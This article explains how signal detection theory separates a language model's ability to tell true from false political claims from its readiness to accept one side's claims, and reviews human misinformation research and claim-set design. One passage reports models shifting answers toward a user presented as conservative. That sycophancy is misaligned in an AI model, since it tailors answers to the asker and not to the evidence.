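# Separating discrimination ability from response bias in language model political accuracy

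## Two ways a model can look partisan when it judges facts

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer factual questions about politics, such as whether crime rose last year or whether a tax cut paid for itself. A model can look partisan on these questions for two reasons. It may be worse at telling true claims from false ones when the claims favour one side. Or it may tell them apart equally well for both sides but accept one side's claims on weaker evidence. Either fault produces mistakes that help one side, and a casual test can easily confuse the two.

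Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes/no judgments that separates these faults. It gives separate numbers for sensitivity, which is how well a judge tells two classes of things apart, and threshold, which is how much evidence the judge needs to say "yes".

### Opinions and factual judgments

Much of the research on political bias in models concerns opinions. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Other researchers give models the questionnaires that political scientists give to people. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the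 Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models all scored left of centre on the 62-item Political Compass Test, with averages between −1.23 and −0.42 on a scale from −2 to +2. The same models gave answers further to the right when the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican, and the models that started furthest left moved the most.

One of the Stanford questions was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Hall says people might agree about the basic facts and disagree about which values matter most. A question like that has no answer key, so nobody can count a model's mistakes on it.

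Some politically charged questions, such as whether a particular rise in the minimum wage reduced hiring, have answers that researchers can check. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, point out that opinion studies show which positions a model appears to endorse, but not whether the same leanings distort its reasoning about such questions. They tested 20 models on published findings from economics. Seventeen were more accurate when the finding matched what a supporter of government intervention would expect than when it matched what a supporter of free markets would expect. Models' factual judgments can therefore lean in practice, but a difference in accuracy doesn't by itself show which of the two faults caused it.

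Signal detection theory can break this lean in factual judgments into its components. The lean need not accompany a lean in opinions. A model could argue against the death penalty whenever someone asks and still judge claims about murder rates even-handedly. The lean also differs from the slant that readers perceive. In Harrison's account, Hall says that an answer may be correct without looking neutral, or the reverse. A model that rejects a popular falsehood will seem biased to some people who believe it, but a test of factual judgment must still credit the model for rejecting it.

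Such a test needs to sort claims by political lean, which is the side that would benefit if the claim were true. "The minimum-wage rise reduced employment" leans right and "the minimum-wage rise did not reduce employment" leans left, regardless of who says them or which is correct.

### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a researcher gives a model a mix of true and false claims and asks whether each one is true. Every answer then falls into one of four cells.

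| | Model answers "true" | Model answers "false" |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Hit | Miss |
| **The claim is false** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that the model judges true. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of false claims that it judges true. These two rates summarize the whole table, since every true claim that isn't a hit is a miss, and every false claim that isn't a false alarm is a correct rejection.

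The vocabulary of signal detection theory comes from radar, where an operator watching a noisy screen has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft. The John Templeton Foundation credits a 1947 memorandum on the statistics of detecting radar targets, written by the mathematician Jess Marcum for the RAND Corporation, with laying the groundwork for the theory. Acoustics Today (2021) places the main development in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal detectors. Wilson "Spike" Tanner, John Swets and David Green then applied the ideas to psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Psychologists have since used the theory to study memory, medical diagnosis, jury decisions and, more recently, belief in fake news.

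In all of those fields, a hit rate alone is nearly useless. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues note in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* that a person can score hits either by distinguishing the two classes or by habitually giving the answer that counts as a hit. Someone who calls every article fake will catch all the fake ones. Similarly, a model that answers "true" to everything has a perfect hit rate but has shown no knowledge. Its false-alarm rate is also 100%, which shows that it isn't distinguishing true statements from false ones.

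### Apparent truth and the threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that all the evidence bearing on a judgment combines into a single quantity. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses the example of a foggy night on which you hear something like footsteps and half see an outline. Together, these clues give you some amount of evidence that a person is there, and you decide "yes" if there is enough of it. For factual claims, the quantity is how true the claim seems.

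True claims have more apparent truth than false claims on average, but an obscure or surprising true claim may have less than a plausible false one. If you plot how often each level of apparent truth occurs, you get two overlapping bell curves, with the one for true claims further to the right. The threshold is a point on the same axis, and the judge accepts claims above it and rejects claims below it. The hit rate is the proportion of true claims above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of false claims above it.

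*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which the lower curve is centred at 0 and the upper curve at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the judge accepts 93% of the true items and 31% of the false ones. These figures fall to 84% and 16% with the threshold at 1, halfway between the centres, and to 69% and 7% with it at 1.5. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also reduces hits. To get more hits and fewer false alarms at once, the curves have to overlap less.

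In a real test nobody sees the curves, but the two rates are enough to work back to them. The tool is z, a function that turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1, and 16% becomes about −1. For true claims, z(H) is the distance from the threshold up to the centre of the true-claim curve. For false claims, z(FA) is the distance from the threshold up to the centre of the false-claim curve, and it comes out negative when that centre lies below the threshold. Subtract one from the other and the threshold drops out, leaving the distance between the two centres. This is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

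d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Average the two distances instead, flip the sign, and the result is how far the threshold sits above the midpoint between the curves. This is c, which textbooks also call the criterion or the response bias:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

In Stanislaw and Todorov's example z(H) is 1.5 and z(FA) is −0.5, so d′ is 2.0 and c is −0.5, as it should be.

A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell true statements from false ones. d′ has no upper limit, but values much above 4 are rare. Batailler and colleagues calculate that a judge with 99% hits and 1% false alarms has a d′ of 4.65. A positive c means that the judge is sceptical, and a negative c means that it is credulous. When the two classes are equally large, a sceptical judge rejects more true statements than it accepts false ones. A judge that accepts 99% of both true and false statements has a c of −2.33, and one that accepts 1%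 of both has a c of +2.33.

A threshold away from the midpoint can be correct. Landy derives an ideal judge's threshold from how common the two classes are and how harmful each kind of error is. Missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless suitcase, so an airport screener has reason to set a low threshold, but the rarity of bombs is a reason to raise it.

The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that if this assumption fails, d′ changes as the threshold moves, even if the overlap between the curves stays the same. Researchers can't test the assumption with yes/no answers alone; they need graded answers, such as confidence ratings.

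The method does not depend on a model having an inner sense of how true a claim appears. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, uses the theory to break down a model's performance and says explicitly that it does not describe how the model thinks. Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can read the probabilities a model assigns to its answers but cannot directly observe how true a claim appears to a person.

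To look for a political lean, the researcher computes d′ and c twice, once for left-leaning claims and once for right-leaning claims, and compares:

- The sensitivity gap is d′ for left-leaning claims minus d′ for right-leaning claims. A positive gap means that the model is better at telling truth from falsehood when the claims favour the left.
- The threshold gap is c for right-leaning claims minus c for left-leaning claims. A positive gap means that right-leaning claims must clear a higher bar.

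The order of subtraction differs so that a positive number indicates an advantage for the left in both cases. Either gap can also be negative.

### Two invented models

Two hypothetical models each judge 400 claims. Half the claims lean left and half lean right, and each half has 100 true and 100 false claims. The counts below are made up and omit the margins of error that real counts would have.

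| Model | Lean of claims | Accepts, of 100 true | Accepts, of 100 false | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 90 | 24 | 1.99 | −0.29 | 83% |
| A | Right | 76 | 10 | 1.99 | +0.29 | 83% |
| B | Left | 90 | 10 | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |
| B | Right | 76 | 24 | 1.41 | 0 | 76% |

In the first row, the hit rate is 0.90, and z(0.90) is 1.28. The false-alarm rate is 0.24, and z(0.24) is −0.71. Subtracting the second z-score from the first gives a d′ of 1.99. Adding the two z-scores and multiplying by −½ gives a c of −0.29.

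Model A is equally good at telling true from false on both sides, so its sensitivity gap is 0. But it accepts left-leaning claims more freely, whether or not they are true, which gives it a threshold gap of 0.58. The registered report *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found that this kind of shift, in favour of one's own side, is also much the larger of the two effects in human partisans. Model B has no threshold gap, because on each side it rejects exactly as many true claims as it accepts false ones. But it has a sensitivity gap of 1.15, because it sorts left-leaning claims well and right-leaning claims rather badly.

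Now suppose a researcher uses only true claims, perhaps because established facts are easy to collect. Models A and B both accept 90 of the left-leaning facts and 76 of the right-leaning ones. Testing them on any number of additional true claims would not distinguish them.

A researcher who uses only false claims gets an arguably worse result. Model A accepts 24 left-leaning falsehoods and 10 right-leaning ones, so it seems to favour the left. Model B accepts 10 left-leaning falsehoods and 24 right-leaning ones, so it seems to favour the right. But B is worse at telling true right-leaning claims from false ones, not more inclined to accept them. This weakness causes false alarms on this test and caused misses on the other.

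Accuracy can hide partisan differences even when the researcher uses both true and false claims. Model A scores 83% on each side because its extra false alarms on left-leaning claims exactly balance its extra misses on right-leaning claims, so its lean doesn't show in the score. Model B's problem does show when accuracy is calculated separately for each side, at 90% on one and 76% on the other, but its accuracy across both sides is also 83%.

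Counting how often each model answers "true" reveals response bias but misses differences in discrimination ability. Model A accepts 114 of the 200 left-leaning claims and 86 of the 200 right-leaning claims, which shows its bias. Model B accepts 100 of each, so the count would not reveal whether it is better at telling true claims from false ones on one side than on the other.

### Why the difference matters

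The two models need different fixes. Model A separates true from false equally well on both sides, so it needs only a change of threshold. If both of its thresholds moved to the midpoint, it would accept about 84 of every 100 true claims and 16 of every 100 false claims, regardless of their political leaning. It would then treat both sides evenly, but its accuracy would rise only from 83% to 84%, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would have little reason to make the change.

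More knowledge would reduce both kinds of mistake A makes without removing its lean. Suppose training raised its d′ to 3 on both sides and left its thresholds unchanged. It would then accept about 96 of 100 left-leaning truths compared with 89 of 100 right-leaning ones, and about 11 of 100 left-leaning falsehoods compared with 4 of 100 right-leaning ones.

For model B, moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing another. Lowering the threshold for right-leaning claims until B accepts 90 of 100 true ones, the same as on the left, would also make it accept about 45 of 100 false ones, up from 24, at a d′ of 1.41. Its accuracy on right-leaning claims would fall from 76% to about 73%. B needs better evidence or better knowledge about the subjects of these claims, for instance through training data that covers them or documents it can consult before it answers.

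A low d′ in B's answers doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared models' answers with those of probes, which are simple classifiers he trained on the models' internal activity. For statements containing negations, the probes identified almost perfectly in every model whether a statement was true. Several of the models still answered poorly until the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant corrected their answers. A model like B might therefore show low sensitivity because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge in some form but fails to use it when answering.

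Older fields have learned that the remedy must match the problem. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often catch fewer defective items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their thresholds for calling an item defective drift, and the remedies that managers adopted for this would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to see the defects. Cacioli makes much the same distinction for language models. A model that cannot discriminate needs better training data or a better design, while one that discriminates well but expresses its confidence badly needs only recalibration.

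The distinction matters in practice because rewriting a model's instructions, the easiest fix, seems to change mostly its threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same two formulas to refusals. They counted an unsafe request as the signal and a refusal as the "yes", so a low c means that a model refuses readily. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it shifted in the same direction in all 13 models. Effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent, and clearer instructions made the models refuse more without reliably making them better at identifying unsafe requests. Three of the 13 models judged samples of only 28 to 30 requests,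 and refusing a request is quite different from judging a political claim. But if the pattern carries over, an instruction to apply the same standard to both sides has a fair chance of helping model A, while model B would still confuse true and false right-leaning claims about as much as before.

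## What the method found in human partisans

Researchers disagree about why people believe fake news. Some blame lazy thinking, in which people accept false headlines without stopping to consider them. Others blame motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusions they want, accepting what makes their side look good and dismissing what makes it look bad. Psychologists have applied signal detection theory to this dispute, and their experiments show how d′ and c behave when the people making the judgments are openly partisan.

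### Lazy thinking and motivated reasoning

In 2019 Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tried to test the two explanations against each other. They showed Americans real and fake headlines, some favourable to Democrats and some to Republicans, and asked how accurate each one was. The participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One puzzle of this kind asks what place you are in after you overtake the runner in second place. (You are in second place, not first.)

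Pennycook and Rand argued that if people use reasoning to defend their side, those who do well on the puzzles should be more likely to fall for fake news that suits them, whereas if people are just lazy, high scorers should be less likely to fall for it. High scorers believed fake news less, whichever party it favoured. Pennycook and Rand concluded that laziness does more than partisanship to make people fall for fake news.

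Batailler and colleagues reanalysed the data from both studies, which covered about 3,400 people. They computed d′ and c twice for each participant, once for headlines that favoured the participant's own party (congruent) and once for headlines that favoured the other party (incongruent). People who did well on the puzzles had a higher d′. Congruence mostly affected c, because participants had a lower threshold for accepting headlines that favoured their own party. A person can therefore be lazy, biased, both or neither, so evidence that people are lazy does not show that they are unbiased.

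The high scorers' thresholds differed between congruent and incongruent headlines by about as much as everyone else's. Contrary to the motivated-reasoning prediction, thinking harder didn't make people more partisan, but it didn't make them less partisan either. In the larger of the two studies, high scorers were also slightly more inclined to call any headline fake, so their resistance to fake news in that study reflected some general scepticism as well as discernment.

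Part of the disagreement is about what counts as partisan bias. Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, explain that Pennycook and Rand expected bias to make people worse at telling true from false when the news was congruent with their politics. People were slightly better at it, so Pennycook and Rand ruled bias out. But a partisan who is simply more willing to judge congruent headlines true can have the same d′ for congruent and incongruent headlines. Pennycook and Rand had noticed that people believe congruent headlines more overall, but they didn't count this as partisan bias.

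Batailler and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments from 2018 on the effect of having seen a headline before. Participants in those experiments first said whether they would share some headlines, then judged the accuracy of the same headlines mixed with new ones. One of the experiments added another round of judgments a week later. In both, earlier exposure lowered c, so people accepted repeated headlines more readily whether they were true or false. The effect on d′ was absent in one experiment and borderline in the other, and in the combined data exposure explained only about 0.1% of the variation. (The published p-value for that combined result is below .001, but the test statistic printed beside it, t = −2.10, corresponds to about .04.)

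Repetition matters for partisanship because Democrats probably see more pro-Democratic headlines than Republicans do, and vice versa. If familiarity alone lowers the threshold, people could apply a lower threshold to their own side's news even without wanting to believe it.

### Four experiments without news sources

Studies of fake news usually show each headline with its source, and the real headlines come from mainstream outlets while the fake ones come from dubious outlets. A participant can then score well by recognising the outlet and ignoring the claim. Gawronski and colleagues removed the sources in four experiments with a total of 2,423 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data.

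Each participant saw 60 headlines, with 15 true and 15 false ones favoring each party. The researchers defined partisan bias as c for incongruent headlines minus c for congruent ones. This difference equals the threshold gap for Democrats and the negative of that gap for Republicans.

Recruiting both parties in equal numbers also helps offset differences in plausibility between pro-Democratic and pro-Republican headlines. If the pro-Republican headlines happen to sound more far-fetched, Democrats will reject more of their incongruent headlines, but Republicans will reject more of their congruent ones, and the two distortions will roughly cancel in the average. A test of a single language model has no opposing group to offset such differences, so it depends more on choosing comparable claims.

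In the first experiment, half of the 373 participants judged whether each headline was true and the other half said whether they would share it online. Congruence had a large effect on c, F(1, 371) = 382, with a partial η² of .507. Partial η² is the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for after setting aside what the other factors explain, and by convention .01 is small and .14 is large. The researchers detected no effect of congruence on d′ (F < 1). People who were good at telling true from false were about as partisan as people who were bad at it. The correlation between d′ and partisan bias was .14 for judgments of truth and .05 for sharing, and neither differed reliably from zero.

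People deciding what to share were more selective than people judging truth, but their choices were almost unrelated to whether the headlines were true, with d′ indistinguishable from zero for both congruent and incongruent headlines. They were still clearly partisan, with a much lower threshold for sharing congruent headlines. The wording of the question can thus remove nearly all the measured sensitivity without removing this bias.

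The second experiment tested whether reflection causes better discernment, since people who do well on puzzles may simply know more about the news. The researchers gave some of the 730 participants seven seconds to report a first reaction and told the others to take their time. Among those judging truth, taking time raised d′ slightly (partial η² = .022). It had no significant effect on partisan bias, which remained large.

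In the fourth experiment, all 569 participants decided which headlines to share, but half first had to say whether each headline was true. Gawronski and colleagues expected this prompt to raise d′ and leave partisan bias unchanged. It raised d′ only slightly (partial η² = .010) and had a larger effect on partisan bias (.054), which shrank because participants became more reluctant to share congruent headlines in particular. The bias was still substantial after the prompt. Because the experiment measured sharing decisions, it doesn't show that a similar prompt would change what people believe.

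Gawronski and colleagues then asked which of the two measures better predicts who accepts false headlines. Both d′ and c are calculated partly from the false-alarm rate, so any correlation between either measure and acceptance of false headlines could be an artefact of the arithmetic. To avoid this, they computed the two measures from half of the headlines and used them to predict answers to the other half. In all four experiments, people with more partisan bias believed more congruent falsehoods and fewer incongruent ones. Overall d′ was a much weaker predictor and often did not predict these beliefs at all.

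### Are people better judges of their own side's news?

Batailler and colleagues found that people had a somewhat higher d′ for congruent headlines, but there was no such difference in the first experiment without sources. The table gives all results as partial η², with Batailler and colleagues' t values converted to that scale.

| Data | Participants | Effect of congruence on c | Effect of congruence on d′ |
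|---|---|---|---|
| Batailler and colleagues, first study reanalysed | 800 | .245 | .119 |
| Batailler and colleagues, second study reanalysed | 2,629 | .104 | .011 |
| Gawronski and colleagues, experiment 1 | 373 | .507 | under .003 |
| Gawronski and colleagues, experiment 2 | 730 | .428 | none reported |
| Gawronski and colleagues, experiment 3 | 751 | .412 | under .002 |
| Gawronski and colleagues, experiment 4 (sharing) | 569 | .395 | .019 |

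Congruence affects c more than d′ in every row. The effects on c are smaller in the reanalysed studies, perhaps because those studies used few headlines per person, which makes each person's scores noisier.

Source names may explain part of the difference in d′, but they can't fully explain it, because the fourth experiment found a small advantage for congruent headlines without displaying sources. The reanalysed studies did display them, and partisans may know which outlets on their own side are reputable while distrusting even the reputable ones that carry unwelcome news. That would make it easier for them to tell true headlines from false ones when the headlines are congruent than when they are incongruent.

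Displaying sources doesn't reliably produce the advantage either. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, showed 760 Americans 32 headlines each, laid out like Facebook posts with an image and a source. Half of the participants had to answer within six seconds. The researchers estimated sensitivity and bias in one statistical model and called an effect credible if its 95% credible interval excluded zero. Congruence had no credible effect on discrimination (−0.08, interval −0.19 to 0.02). It did affect bias, by 0.21. Their bias measure runs in the opposite direction to c, so the threshold was about 0.21 lower for clearly congruent headlines than for clearly incongruent ones.

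Time pressure reduced discrimination from 1.44 to 1.17 and left the effect of congruence on bias unchanged. Less time to think made people less accurate but no more partisan, which agrees with the reflection experiment.

Two other explanations for the d′ difference seem at least as likely as source names. One is that it arose by chance from the choice of headlines. Batailler and colleagues warn that small sets of headlines can distort results, and the effect in their first data set is about ten times that in their second. The other is that people know more about their own side's news because they follow it more closely. Sultan and colleagues discarded headlines that more than 40% of test readers recognised, which may have removed the headlines that would have shown this difference in knowledge.

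The largest body of evidence comes from a meta-analysis of individual answers, *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 256,337 judgments by 11,561 participants in 31 American experiments. When news favoured participants' own side, their bias shifted by 0.29 towards answering "true" (interval 0.22 to 0.37). The effect on discrimination was 0.10 (interval −0.01 to 0.20). People may well be slightly better at judging news that favours their own side, but the evidence for a shift in bias is much stronger.

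A 0.29 shift changes acceptance rates by about 10 percentage points for a judge with the average discrimination in these studies, 1.19, whose thresholds for congruent and incongruent headlines sit equally far on either side of the midpoint. This judge would accept about 77% of true congruent headlines and 67% of true incongruent ones, along with 33% of false congruent headlines and 23% of false incongruent ones.

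Reflection doesn't appear to remove partisan bias, and more reflective people may even show slightly more of it. In the meta-analysis, people who did better on the reflection puzzles had higher discrimination but also a somewhat larger effect of congruence on bias (0.16, interval 0.09 to 0.24). Batailler and colleagues had found no sign that careful thinkers are more partisan. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is modest and some studies with large, representative samples have failed to find it.

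### Differences between Democrats and Republicans

The meta-analysis found a sizeable difference in discrimination between the parties. Republicans scored 0.42 lower than Democrats, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.51. If two judges differed by that much around the average of 1.19, and neither had a response bias, they would be right about 76% and 69% of the time. Republicans were also slightly more inclined to answer "true" in general. Congruence shifted both parties' thresholds by similar amounts, although Batailler and colleagues had found a somewhat larger shift among Republicans.

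This difference is between groups of judges, so it doesn't show that anyone judges right-leaning claims less well than left-leaning ones, which is what a sensitivity gap measures. Recruitment platform also made more difference to discrimination than party did. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk outscored those from another platform, Lucid, by 0.60.

Sultan and colleagues suggest that Republicans and Democrats are exposed to different information. They cite earlier research that found that misinformation tends to favour conservative positions, true news tends to favour liberal ones, and Republicans encounter more articles from unreliable websites. People who see more falsehoods that favour their side have more chances to come to believe them.

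An environment like this can also make two equally able people appear to differ in ability on a test. Suppose every false claim on the test leans right and every true claim leans left. A Republican and a Democrat both have a d′ of 1.5 for claims of either lean, and a c of −0.3 for congruent claims and +0.3 for incongruent ones. The Republican accepts 67% of the true claims and 33% of the false ones, while the Democrat accepts 85% and 15%. A researcher who computes d′ from these rates gets 0.9 for the Republican and 2.1 for the Democrat, even though they differ only in which side they favour.

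Real news is not so lopsided, but a test made from the most widely shared stories may lean the same way. The same error would arise with a language model. If most of the false claims in the test favour the right, a model that accepts left-leaning claims more readily will seem better at telling true claims from false ones. Gawronski and colleagues prevented this by using equal numbers of true and false claims on each side.

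This artefact probably doesn't explain the whole party difference in the meta-analysis, because the statistical model estimates the effects of congruence and party separately. The remaining difference could reflect knowledge, habits or the use of cues. Showing a headline's source raised discrimination by 0.44 on average, and it helped Republicans more than Democrats.

### Rejecting truths and accepting falsehoods

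Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2024) argue in *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* that public worry about misinformation, which mostly concerns gullibility, is misdirected. They hold that people are quite good at telling true from false information, that partisan bias is strong and pervasive, and that people reject unwelcome truths much more than they accept welcome falsehoods. If they are right about the last point, inaccurate beliefs come more from excessive doubt than from excessive trust.

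This asymmetry requires a general tendency to answer "false" as well as partisan bias. With partisan bias alone, a person's threshold for unwelcome claims is as far above the midpoint as their threshold for welcome claims is below it. If d′ is the same for both, they reject unwelcome truths exactly as often as they accept welcome falsehoods. In their review of this research, *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish three factors: sensitivity, the overall threshold, and what they now call myside bias, the tendency to accept information that agrees with one's own views.

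The studies disagree about the overall threshold. Participants in the time-pressure study were sceptical of headlines they didn't recognise. The estimates for those with unlimited time imply that a typical participant would reject about 41% of unwelcome truths and accept about 16% of welcome falsehoods, which fits the argument well. The meta-analysis found almost no overall bias in either direction, and its estimates imply rates of 34% and 32%.

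Participants ranged from clearly sceptical in some studies in the meta-analysis to clearly credulous in others. Sultan and colleagues suggest that the selection of headlines may explain this variation, or that participants may grow suspicious when they realise a study is about misinformation. So partisans may show more doubt than gullibility in many experiments without having a stable tendency to do so. The difference between a person's two thresholds is the more robust finding because it appears in both sceptical and credulous samples.

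The overall threshold also matters when researchers evaluate lessons in spotting fake news. Batailler and colleagues point out that such lessons can appear to work merely by making people distrust all news. The students would then catch more falsehoods but also reject more truths, and a test that used only fake headlines would measure only the improvement.

### Motivation or knowledge

Two explanations could account for why partisans apply different thresholds. The motivational explanation is that accepting good news about their party and rejecting bad news protects an identity they care about. The other is that partisans know, or believe they know, different things. Someone who has read many stories about a senator's honesty has some reason to doubt a headline about the senator taking bribes, whether or not they care about the senator. People who doubt claims that conflict with well-supported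 beliefs are roughly following Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of how to revise beliefs in light of evidence. Both explanations predict the same difference in c, so researchers have to vary something else to tell them apart.

Two studies suggest that partisans mostly believe their answers and aren't just giving them to support their party. Both studies tied money to accuracy, which should discourage insincere answers. *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* reports a survey from July 2020 in which partisans disagreed about COVID-19 even when wrong answers cost them money. The time-pressure study paid participants five pence for every headline they judged correctly, and congruence still shifted their thresholds. The sums were small, and the results don't show whether the beliefs come from motivation or from knowledge.

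Gawronski and colleagues designed the third of their four experiments to test the motivational account against the knowledge account. The 751 participants ranked 11 values and characteristics, such as a sense of humour and relationships with friends and family. Half of them then wrote about why their top choice mattered, and the other half wrote about a time they had failed to live up to it. Writing about why a value matters usually makes people feel better about themselves. If the motivational account is right, they should then have less need to defend their identity, and their partisan bias should shrink. But this kind of writing also makes people more confident in their views. If the knowledge account is right, that confidence should make them more dismissive of claims that contradict those views, and their bias should grow.

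The exercise changed both feelings and confidence, but partisan bias was nearly the same in the two groups (p = .82). Perhaps neither process was at work, or perhaps both were and they cancelled out. In a further analysis, more confident participants showed more partisan bias when they judged truth, but not when they decided what to share. Participants who felt better about themselves showed slightly less bias, but that result was not statistically significant. Similarly, in the first experiment, people who rated themselves as good at spotting made-up news were both more accurate and more partisan.

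These correlations favoured the knowledge account, but only weakly. Confidence may cause partisan bias, but habitually dismissing the other side's news could also make a person confident. Neither experiment could control what participants already knew, because Democrats and Republicans had spent years reading different things.

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, solved that problem by giving people new identities at random. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, the researchers gave more than 600 Americans a sham personality test, then told them they belonged to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The participants next judged statements that flattered one country or the other, such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than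 Greece. Because the teams were assigned at random, members of Team Spain had no reason to know more about Spain than members of Team Greece did.

Across two experiments with 1,411 participants, people had lower thresholds for statements that suited their assigned team than for statements that didn't. Neither differences in knowledge nor years of seeing one side's headlines more often can explain this result. It is the best evidence so far that identity alone can change the threshold, and it makes motivation a more likely explanation than it seemed after the inconclusive 2023 experiment.

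The experiments with random teams don't show that identity explains most of the difference between real Democrats and Republicans. They may understate the force of motivation in politics, because people surely care less about a team they joined minutes ago than about their party. But they also remove, by design, the effects of knowledge and familiarity, which could be large outside the laboratory. In the six studies in the meta-analysis that asked about familiarity, recognising a headline shifted bias by 1.03 towards "true". Sultan and colleagues warn that part or even all of the congruence effect they measured could be due to familiarity. The random teams show that familiarity can't explain the whole effect in every setting, but they don't show how much of it familiarity explains in politics.

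The experiments also leave some doubt about people's motivation. People might accept flattering claims about Spain to protect their self-image, as Hubeny and colleagues argue, or they might just be answering as they think a loyal team member should. An experiment that paid the teams for correct answers could help distinguish these explanations.

If partisan bias came only from differences in knowledge, giving everyone the same facts should eventually remove it. Hubeny told the Association for Psychological Science that the results are evidence against relying on shared information alone, and that few effective interventions yet address motivation.

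## Choosing the claims

A test of one language model has no opposing group of judges to balance it, so if the left-leaning and right-leaning claims differ in anything besides their lean, that difference will look like a property of the model.

The set needs four cells of claims, with true and false claims that lean left and true and false claims that lean right. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) used such a set in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* to study how ChatGPT's fact-checks affect readers. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, they used 40 political headlines, half true and half false, with an equal mix favouring each party. That is about ten per cell, so a single answer changes that cell's rate by about ten percentage points. Averaging over many participants reduces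 this effect, but a test of one model needs far more claims.

### Which side a claim favours

The most direct way to establish a claim's lean is to ask raters from both parties. They see each claim without its source and say which party it would help if it were true, and how much. The wording "if it were true" matters because a rater who thinks a claim is a smear might otherwise answer that it hurts the party spreading it. The researcher keeps the claims that both groups place on the same side and checks that all four cells are about equally partisan.

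The speaker's party is a poor guide to a claim's political lean, though it is easier to look up. A Republican senator who admits that his party's tax cut increased the deficit has made a left-leaning claim. Misclassifying claims can make the measured threshold gap too small. The hypothetical model A from earlier had a gap of 0.58, but the measured gap would be only 0.34 if a fifth of the claims on each side belonged on the other.

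### Which claims are true

Fact-checkers' archives are the obvious source of claims with verdicts, but fact-checkers have rated few of them true. Wack and Warren (2026) found in *Fact-check?* that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". At that rate, a researcher would have to search 2,500 verdicts to find 200 true claims, before sorting them by political lean. If the researcher filled the gap with sentences from government statistics, a model could tell true claims from false ones by style alone.

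Posts that ordinary people doubt may be a better source of claims. Wack and Warren also collected requests in which X users asked the site's chatbot, Grok, whether a post was true. Of the posts on which Grok gave a definite verdict, it rated 51.4% true. Grok's verdicts can't serve as the answer key for a test of chatbots, so someone else would still have to establish which posts are true.

Professional fact-checkers often disagree about posts like these. Wack and Warren cite a study in which three fact-checkers rated 188 posts that people had asked chatbots about, and agreed only 59.3% of the time. Errors in the answer key can look like faults in the model. Suppose a model accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, for both left-leaning and right-leaning claims, which gives a d′ of 2.56. If a tenth of the right-leaning claims labeled true are actually false, and a tenth of those labeled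 false are actually true, the measured rates for right-leaning claims become 82% and 18%, and d′ drops to 1.83. The researcher would report a sensitivity gap of 0.73 caused entirely by labeling errors.

One-sided errors are worse. If the checkers are too harsh on the right, so that a tenth of the right-leaning claims they mark false are really true, the same even-handed model will seem to accept 18% of right-leaning falsehoods. Its measured threshold gap will be −0.18, which wrongly suggests that it favours the right. A model that shared the checkers' prejudice would agree with their mistakes and look better than the even-handed one.

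The best protection is to have checkers with different politics judge each claim independently and without seeing who made it. Untrained raters are a weaker substitute. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that crowd workers overestimated the truth of statements associated with the Australian Labor Party relative to those associated with its rival, the Liberal Party, although the workers' own politics made no detectable difference.

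X's Community Notes system draws on people with different politics. Users write notes on posts, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. But X never displays notes that confirm a post, so the system can supply only false claims. Researchers also can't treat posts without a note as true, because only 7% of the posts that Grok judged false had a displayed note.

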